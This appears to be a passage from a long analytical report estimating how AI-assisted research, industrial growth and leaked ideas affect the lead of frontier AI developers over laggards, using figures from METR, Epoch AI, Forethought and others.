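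In September 2026 Anthropic published an automation index for its own research and development. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the share of work "led" by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rose from under 1% in February to about 26% in August. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude examined how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI working entirely alone). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it does most of the task from a general instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5.

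The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but an AI developed by Anthropic made the ratings, and the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old speed, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. In practice AI also speeds up much of the other 74%, so the index can't replace a direct measure of speed.

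According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

A newer measurement comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems and studies their risks. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

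If this speedup applied to a frontier that had been gaining about 15 points a year, it would now gain nearly 30, or 23 to 42 across METR's interval. Software progress must have sped up by more than 1.9 times, because compute also contributes to overall progress and its growth had not accelerated. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress, it would now be advancing 2.8 times as fast. Anthropic's August statement may therefore already be out of date. The change does not appear in Epoch AI's trend for released models, but METR's finding is based on unreleased models.

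The 1.9 figure is best treated as provisional. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, saying the details could help competitors. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. The finding covers only one developer.

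Workers' own estimates are much higher but have been unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 had found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an earlier METR experiment with experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down. Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would overstate the effect on research, which also depends on experiments.

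### Whether the loop sustains itself

A leader can become faster without its loop being self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They treat growth in chips paid for by AI's earnings as a separate and slower loop. Their condition for the software loop is

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

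If r is 1, the self-improvement loop sustains itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. That much extra effort eventually raises software efficiency by about 15%, which is worth one more point.

To estimate the actual rise, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Around the time of the earlier release, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which makes s about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", although the loops appear to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true effect further below the threshold.

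But the conclusion is sensitive to r. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% they calculated. On the other hand, research input may have grown much faster than they assumed, which would mean a lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster input growth would also explain some of the recent acceleration without a strong loop. The loop is probably below the threshold, but the margin is not reliable.

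Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is a loose first draft and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasts made before the recent measurements look too cautious. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median expert forecaster 8%, that the growth rate of *effective compute* (software efficiency combined with the amount of compute) would triple by 2029. METR's result implies that this growth rate has already nearly doubled at Anthropic.

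### Signs that the loop has closed

We could conclude little from a company's announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun. As the METR note points out, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous or ever-faster progress. The two events that matter are the loop *closing*, when AI can carry out a whole round without people, and the loop becoming self-sustaining, when r × s passes 1. Either can happen first. A closed loop won't sustain itself if improvements get harder too quickly, and a loop that still needs people can sustain itself if AI makes them productive enough.

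The clearest sign of closure would be important research done at AL5, including choosing what to study and deciding that a new model is ready. AL5 work would have to include the slowest steps, since one remaining human task can hold up the rest. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role at Anthropic, and no evidence of major bottlenecks ahead.

The key measure of self-sustaining growth is the gain in research effort per ECI point. Anthropic's employees said that the newest internal model made them twice as productive as Claude Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. If fewer than about five points separate the two models, the gain is more than 15% per point. Polls are weak evidence for this, and a trial that randomly assigned older or newer models to research teams would be far better. Progress that kept speeding up for a year while the developer's staff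 and chips did not grow would also be a strong sign of self-sustaining growth.

Falling generation times would show that the acceleration could continue, and Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report them. The breadth of the gains also matters. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while advancing more slowly at strategy, persuasion or work in unfamiliar settings. The leader's research would then speed up without giving it as large an advantage in a conflict.

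None of these signs would prove that an acceleration will last. Ord shows that a high return measured over a limited period doesn't establish what happens afterward, and small errors matter a great deal when the true value is near the threshold. No AI company has published what share of its research spending goes on running AI researchers, so outsiders can't directly measure the strength of the feedback loop.

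## Estimating how much industrial growth adds to the lead

A laggard can copy a training method in months, but to get chips and electricity it has to build its own factories and power stations, buy from other people's, or seize them. For now, an industrial lead probably adds only a few ECI points a year to the leader's advantage. AI's help in research adds about ten, if METR's figure for Anthropic is right. An industrial lead could matter far more once robots can do most physical work, because an economy that makes its own workers might double in size every year or two.

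### From chip designs to mines

AI can take over chip design before chip manufacturing, because most design work happens on computers. Better designs get more computation out of the same factories, and the extra computation runs more AI designers. Forethought expects this loop to start later than the software loop. Much of the necessary knowledge passes between engineers inside chip companies, where AI developers can't train on it, and new hardware needs physical tests.

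Research on chips has had much higher returns than research on software. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. Computing power therefore doubled 20 times while investment doubled about four times, so the return to research, r, was nearly 5, compared with roughly 1 for software. The return to design work alone must be lower, because some of the money bought equipment. Forethought gives chip design about a 65% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, compared with 50% for software.

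Chip production follows a simpler rule, which economists call *constant returns to scale*. Twice as many factories, with twice as many workers and machines, can make about twice as many chips. At present a country can double its factories but not its workforce, so the rule is of little use. Robots that could run factories and build more robots would remove that limit. Forethought estimates an 80% chance that this loop would sustain an acceleration, although each round would take years.

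The expansion then has to reach everything that chips and robots need, including mines, power stations and machine tools. Without robots, extra AI would eventually lose its value. 80,000 Hours imagines a point where everyone already has the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision, and another chip earns less than it costs. Robots would give the AI far more to do by letting it take on physical work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work.

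### How fast the stock could double

Binder's estimate of industrial growth is the most detailed. He used the US government's *input-output tables*, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that an aluminium smelter needs. He used them to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and nearly all output went into more machines, factories and power. Output would double in about a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. If only half the output went back into growth, it would double in 20 months.

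The calculation assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, but no new production technology. Binder considers it conservative because it uses production methods designed for human workers. But in his model of the transition, growth starts slowly. Overall production takes several years to double because there are few robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

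Other estimates range widely. 80,000 Hours describes a calculation in which Epoch AI added a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 to a standard growth model. Output grew 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the doubling time for factories and machines at about a year soon after AGI. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. 80,000 Hours points out that fruit flies copy themselves that quickly, so physics allows it, but industry would also have to copy its chip factories.

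Present growth depends on the product. The AI computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, whereas robot production doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*

| What doubles | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New AI computing power, since 2024 | 9 months | Epoch AI |
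| Robot production today | about 3 years | Epoch AI |
| World output, with robots under $10,000 | 2.6 years | 80,000 Hours |
| Automated economy, half its output reinvested | 20 months | Binder |
| Automated economy, maximum rate | about 1 year | Binder |
| Factories and machines soon after AGI | about 1 year | Forethought |

Robot production can't grow much faster than its present trend until new factories open. Most components are plentiful, but Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-precision gears limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. 80,000 Hours suggests that converted car factories could make between 100 million and a billion robots a year. The lower figure is 200 times what the gear supply now allows, so the conversion would have to include suppliers too.

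### What a shorter doubling time is worth

Suppose a leader and a laggard start with equal industrial stocks. The leader's stock doubles every year and the laggard's every 18 months.

| Years | Leader | Laggard | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 4 times |
| 12 | 4,096 | 256 | 16 times |

The advantage after t years is 2^(t/T₁ − t/T₂), where T₁ and T₂ are the leader's and the laggard's doubling times in years. In this case it doubles every three years. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly gives four times the production, but the advantage stays at four if both sides then grow at the same rate.

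If training compute grows in line with the industrial stock, the table can be converted to ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. A fourfold advantage is two doublings, or 9 points, which is about the present gap between released models. Over six years, that is only 1.5 points a year. But the score doesn't measure much of what a larger stock provides. A leader with four times as many chips and factories can also run four times as many copies of a model and make four times as many drones.

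### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader that is already larger may not need a shorter doubling time at the start. Forethought argues that after AGI an economy could turn its output into more workers, and that those workers would also make discoveries that raised everyone's output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. A simple formula for this makes the growth rate proportional to size:

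Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and initially grows at a rate of 30% a year. The rest of the world, trading freely as one economy, has 40% and so starts growing at 20% a year.

| Years | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
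| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 3.3 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would stay at 60%. This formula, like the software formula with r above 1, gives an infinite result soon after the last row, so it would stop being accurate before then. Once both sides were doubling as fast as anyone can build factories, their shares would stop changing. Later, the leader would reach the limits of technology and the others could catch up, unless it had used its lead to claim resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes (less than a billionth reaches Earth).

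A leader with less than half of world output would lose this contest if everyone else traded freely, because they would then grow as one larger economy. The US has about 25%, but Forethought thinks a rise similar to Britain's during the industrial revolution, when Britain's share grew eightfold, could take it to about 70%. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, since no country makes everything it needs. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Forethought considers a sudden split that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader whose economy doubled every year would recover in about 19 months with its share of world output intact, and a gradual split would do it less harm.

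A harder problem is that trade spreads the industrial stock itself. Most of the world's workers, factories and machines are outside the US, so American AI companies would earn most by helping foreign firms use them. For example, German factories might follow instructions from American AI to build new kinds of robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales. Forethought thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, and regards the copying of the leader's technology as the most convincing objection to the whole argument.

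Limited raw materials are a weaker objection. Binder finds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years. He also thinks many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base. But a country that lacked an essential ore would still depend on its suppliers, however fast the world economy could grow.

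Retaliation is the largest gap in the argument, and Forethought deliberately sets it aside. A commenter on the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* posted to the discussion forum LessWrong thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacks it or imposes a very strict embargo. That is a lot to assume, because in the example above the rest of the world still has 31% of output after two years, along with whatever weapons it had at the start, and new factories are hard to hide.

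A single company would have to grow much more. Forethought imagines one with $1 trillion of factories and machines, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake everyone else in nine months, before a rival matched its AI, the company would have to double its stock every month. Forethought initially thought this unlikely, but later found it more plausible for a company whose software progress had just accelerated rapidly.

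### Who has the computing power now

AI chips are the most important part of the industrial stock today, and most of them are in the US. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1, whereas 80,000 Hours gives 16 to 1.

Smuggling is one reason nobody knows the ratio well. Analysts measure computing power in *H100-equivalents*, multiples of the power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so they can use more computing power than China contains. ByteDance, which owns TikTok,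 runs a cluster in Norway, for example.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best AI developers, rent the vast majority of the compute they use, so their suppliers could cut them off. The owners in turn depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But a crisis over Taiwan would not necessarily help China catch up, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to disruptions in chip supply.

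At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, a 7 to 1 advantage in training compute adds 13 points, and a 16 to 1 advantage adds 18. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind, or 15 points at the frontier's recent speed. The measured gap is 8 to 10 points, and copying probably explains part of the difference. National totals are also a poor guide to the size of any one training run, because several competing American developers share US computing power and use much of it to serve customers.

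### Whether Chinese chipmaking catches up

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Those who expect the gap to close point to Huawei's growth. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the market research firm Futurum, reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost 14-fold between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. Futurum expects the present constraints on Chinese AI chips to end in 2027 or 2028, and gives 2028 as the date for the newest high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

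But that growth relied heavily on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the company to use up its stockpile in 2026. As Chinese factories expand, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, its advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives an advantage of about 100-fold, so Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year if it used only Chinese memory.

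A fall from 4% to 1% in two years is an average of one halving a year. If Chinese developers' training compute fell behind at the same pace, they would lose about 4.5 ECI points a year relative to the leader. Imported, smuggled and rented chips should keep the actual loss well below that.

The 2030s are harder to predict. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, when Huawei plans to release its first AI chip with stacked layers of circuits. China's own advanced chip-printing machines probably won't be ready before then. If they work, China could make large numbers of chips even while its designs were behind. Robots would also make general manufacturing strength more important. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. A chip shortage can therefore be relied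 on to slow Chinese laggards only for the rest of this decade, and only if export controls hold.

### Telling compounding from heavy spending

Revenue from AI already pays for some of its expansion. 80,000 Hours reports that frontier companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, and takes this as a sign that earnings have begun to fund chips that bring in more earnings. But people still build and staff the factories, and revenue doesn't cover all the spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed in June 2026 that capital spending by the five largest data-centre owners was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Growth has also slowed. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

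One developer's growth can be a misleading measure of industrial growth, because the developer may only be taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could rapidly raise their shares of AI compute over the next few years, but that continued growth would then require an economic transformation.

The clearest sign of compounding would be several years of fast growth in factories, robots and power while the number of human workers stayed flat and outside funding stopped. Other strong evidence would be chip factories opening within months of the decision to build them, or the time it takes the number of robots to double falling from three years towards one.

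Electricity is a better test of an industrial explosion than high machinery prices or a shortage of construction workers. Binder expects fierce competition for machinery and construction workers at the start of an explosion, but any investment boom can cause that, so it would prove little. Outsiders can measure electricity, and generating capacity is expensive to add. In Binder's model, the second doubling takes half as long as the first. Borrowed money could pay for one doubling in four years, but it would be much harder to achieve the next in two by borrowing alone.

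## Estimating what laggards gain from leaked and published ideas

Laggards often learn the leader's methods within months. At recent rates of progress, learning them a month sooner adds very roughly 0.6 to 1 ECI point. Knowing what works also saves a laggard some failed experiments, which frees chips for training. Even together, these gains probably don't make up for having only a tenth of the leader's compute.

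### How ideas get out

Papers describe methods and results that anyone can use, but they leave out most failed attempts and many practical details. Published ideas have also spread slowly in other industries. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure the usual delay between US firms, and finds 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Ideas in AI spread much faster, partly because researchers post papers online before journal review.

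People who change employers take with them much of what published papers leave out. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that people learn AI skills mainly on the job at companies that are already good at AI. A company that hires them gets their technical insights, ways of using tools and rules of thumb.

Engineers also pass on the same sort of know-how in smaller pieces through gossip. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains why those at competing firms talk to each other. Much of what they need is too specialised to have been published, working it out alone is slow and expensive, and the person most likely to know the answer often works for a rival.

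Anyone can also study a released product. Its speed and price are clues to the model's size, and its answers show what it can do and where it fails. A laggard that trains on those answers is distilling the model, and can gain some of its abilities as well as ideas. Spies can steal documents and code, or even the parameters, which would give the laggard the leader's model itself.

The least a laggard can learn is that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister ran the first in 1954, and a rival beat his time within seven weeks. Knowing that something is possible can also affect what a company chooses to work on. A source told the newsletter AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be making self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek was looking for something important to do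 at the time, and its other options included nuclear fusion and air taxis.

### What it costs to follow

In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) estimated the cost of imitation in older industries, using 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms gave detailed estimates for the other 14. On average, legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long.

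Imitation costs varied widely around the averages, as Mansfield later described in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. About one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to invent, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents didn't disclose. Patents did little to prevent copying. They typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

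An imitator that can copy a model in 70% of the time the leader took to develop it still doesn't catch up if it waits for each launch. Suppose the leader launches a new generation every ten months and the follower copies each one in seven. The follower reaches every generation seven months late, when the leader is already 70% of the way to the next. To get closer, it has to start before the launch, using papers and rumours, or do some of the next generation's research itself.

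Doing research also makes a company better at copying. Mansfield found that firms with large research budgets were quick to adopt what others had developed, because their own work helped them judge and adapt it. But a company that is good at copying isn't necessarily good at leading. Mansfield's 1980s comparison, *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, found that Japanese firms developed new products faster and more cheaply than American firms, but apparently only when the technology came from outside the firm.

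A follower gains mainly by avoiding failed experiments. If ten approaches look equally promising and only one works, a developer that tries them in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average, while a follower that knows which approach worked needs only one. The follower still has to make that approach work with its own data, chips and model, and a leak rarely includes the right settings for those. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy a great deal.

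As a rough estimate, suppose a laggard has a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute and, like OpenAI, spends about 10% of it on final training runs. Its final run would be ten times smaller than OpenAI's, which puts it 15 ECI points behind at 4.5 points per doubling of training compute. If copying let the laggard spend a third of its compute on the final run, the run would be three times smaller than OpenAI's and the gap would fall to 7 points. The one-third share is an assumption, but the share must stay below half as long as experiments take more compute than training. Under that condition, the laggard would remain more than 4.5 points behind even if it knew all of the leader's methods.

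### Two fast followers

The best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. When DeepMind presented the program in late 2020, the company explained the general design but not the exact architecture or the training methods. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, according to figures Epoch AI read off a graph. RoseTTAFold may have needed only half as much training compute.

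DeepMind published the full method on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out, so the academics had to work from the outline. With that outline and the knowledge that the approach worked, they closed most of the gap to DeepMind's accuracy. The remaining ten points probably reflect details DeepMind had withheld, though having less compute may also have contributed.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning traces. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ *FLOP*, or arithmetic operations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 estimate is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from its earlier model GPT-4o and needed little compute to teach it to reason.

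If the guess is right, DeepSeek followed within four months with a tenth of the compute. Leaked ideas can't explain all of that, because DeepSeek had efficient methods of its own, and OpenAI claims that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to a rumour that Epoch AI finds believable, Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, which is a better sign of how little a strong rival needs to be told.

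A follower can reproduce a method sooner than it can release a model that uses it. Even if it understood everything on the day of the leader's launch, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Measured lags of four to seven months therefore leave only one to four months to work out what the leader did. A follower can release sooner by adding the new method to a model it has already trained, as DeepSeek did with R1.

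### How quickly old capabilities get cheaper

These cases could be exceptions, so it helps to look at many models at once. Researchers who do this estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, looked at models at the frontier. They began with three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods but different amounts of compute, so the scores show what compute alone adds. On the paper's own scale, multiplying compute by e added 0.168 units. Frontier models gained another 0.297 units a year that extra compute didn't explain. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed each year by a factor of

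e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on the 0.168, which differs between the families. The full range is from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient methods, whether or not those models were the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis index, the analysis identifies each successive model that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier one. It then fits a line through these models to estimate how much the required compute falls each year. Across scores, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average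 was about 60-fold.

Each estimate implies how many months from now a laggard could match the leader's present model if it has a tenth of the leader's compute and gets no more. The compute needed for that model must first fall tenfold, which takes 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln(f) months, where f is the factor by which it falls each year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Months until a tenth is enough |
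|---|---|---|
| Main phase of training only, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 25 |
| Frontier models, Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 |
| Models with the most efficient methods, Ho and colleagues | 9-fold | 13 |
| Cheapest model at each score, median, MIRI | 16-fold | 10 |
| Cheapest model at each score, weighted average, MIRI | 60-fold | 7 |

A laggard whose own compute triples every year would wait seven months at the 16-fold rate instead of ten.

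The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast methods improve at the frontier, so they left out distilled models. MIRI estimated how cheaply anyone could later match an existing model, so it included the gains from distillation and from knowing that a match is possible. The threefold figure is from older research and leaves out everything developers do after the main phase of training, such as teaching a model to reason.

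Some of the difference is probably error. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* bases its estimate on yearly falls in required compute that range from twofold at one score to 30,000-fold at another. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the high results came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. The MIRI author removed both models and got nearly the same answer, with a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim.

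He still thought the method exaggerates progress. Developers of later models are more likely to have trained them with the benchmarks in mind, and reasoning models save on training partly by using more compute for each answer. Yet he forecast that the same test would show a fall of about 13-fold over the year to September 2026. The MIRI author expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. They also agreed that threefold was too low.

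*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the claims of fast exponential gains and gives a lower estimate. One of its checks is nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at 1/600 of the training cost. Over about seven years, that is only a 2.5-fold reduction a year, and some of it comes from cheaper chips. But GPT-2 is now so weak that few developers have any reason to reproduce it cheaply, so newer capabilities may get cheaper much faster.

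All of these figures include what laggards invent for themselves, so none measures leaks alone. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closest to separating the two. They compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and estimated how much of the difference in performance came from compute, from progress shared by all developers, and from the advantages of particular developers. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about threefold a year.

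Much know-how stayed private. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Their advantages include better data, stronger teacher models and secret methods. Data may matter most, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data. A laggard that copies an algorithm from a paper still has to make, buy or steal the data.

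The yearly falls in the compute needed also let us estimate how far a delay sets a laggard back. If the leader's methods cut that compute by a factor of three to six each year, a year of new methods adds 7 to 12 ECI points, again at 4.5 points per doubling. A laggard that learns everything six months late loses 4 to 6 points. If self-improvement tripled the leader's software progress, the same delay would lose it 11 to 17 points. The gap would therefore grow unless leaks sped up as much as the leader's research.

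### Why leaks don't make up for ten times less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Epoch AI asks whether developers with so much less compute can make up the difference by being more efficient. In its analysis, an idea narrows the gap only if it helps the laggard more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has over ten times the effective compute.

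A laggard might catch up by inventing more than the leader. A shortage of compute forces developers to economise, and DeepSeek has developed influential methods for saving memory and for reinforcement learning. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI notes that the most important ideas behind today's models came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute.

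Researchers disagree about how much compute it takes to invent better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements to the main phase of training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that a team with only eight H100 chips could have developed half of them. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Both findings can be true, because half of the improvements may account for much less than half of the gains. In that case, a laggard can contribute many small ideas and still depend on the leader for the big ones.

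Ideas and people also move towards the leader, so copying favours the laggards less than it seems to. OpenAI loses researchers to smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but it also hires them from universities and small companies. Laggards that release their models openly show everyone how they built them. A leader that reads what the laggards publish, but keeps its own work secret, might even learn more from them than they learn from it.

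Many ideas are also more useful to developers with more compute. According to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the past decade's efficiency gains in the main phase of training came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

Mertens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models to compute, and expect developers without enough of it to fall behind. Away from the frontier, better methods matter much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a fairly low score fell fiftyfold. So ideas greatly help developers reproduce an old capability with less compute, but help them less in matching the newest one. However, the data end in March 2025 and include few reasoning models, which were an unusually large advance in method.

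Epoch AI's case is weaker on how much each side learns from the other. Ideas flow both ways, but a leader that is far ahead has less to learn from those behind it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead models ideas as flowing only from the leader to the follower. These ideas close about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so copying slows as the follower gets closer. In the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. With the leader's compute, it would need 4.4 months.

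Gan chose the 11% to fit a scenario, so it isn't evidence of how fast ideas spread. But his example shows that compute makes a large difference even when a lot leaks.

The measured gap provides a rough check on these estimates. A final run one-third the size puts the laggard an estimated 7 points behind, and learning the methods six months late adds another 4 to 6. The total of 11 to 13 points is somewhat more than the measured 8 to 10. Distillation and the laggards' own inventions may explain the difference, or the assumptions may be slightly off.

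### Using the leader's model as a researcher

Laggards could gain more from following the leader once AI systems do much of the research. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI research, argues that self-improvement might not protect the leader. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to help build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to help build GPT-8, and then releases GPT-8. A rival can then use GPT-8 to do the research for GPT-9. Because the rival never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8, it has spent far less than OpenAI and could end up ahead.

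Whitfill is right that the rival can use GPT-8 as an AI researcher without having to develop it, but OpenAI has GPT-8 too, and had it first. The rival's researcher is equally good, but the rival has fewer copies of it, fewer chips for its experiments, and no access to OpenAI's unpublished results. The rival also can't improve GPT-8 itself, because OpenAI keeps the parameters, so it has to bring its own model up to GPT-8's level or train a new one.

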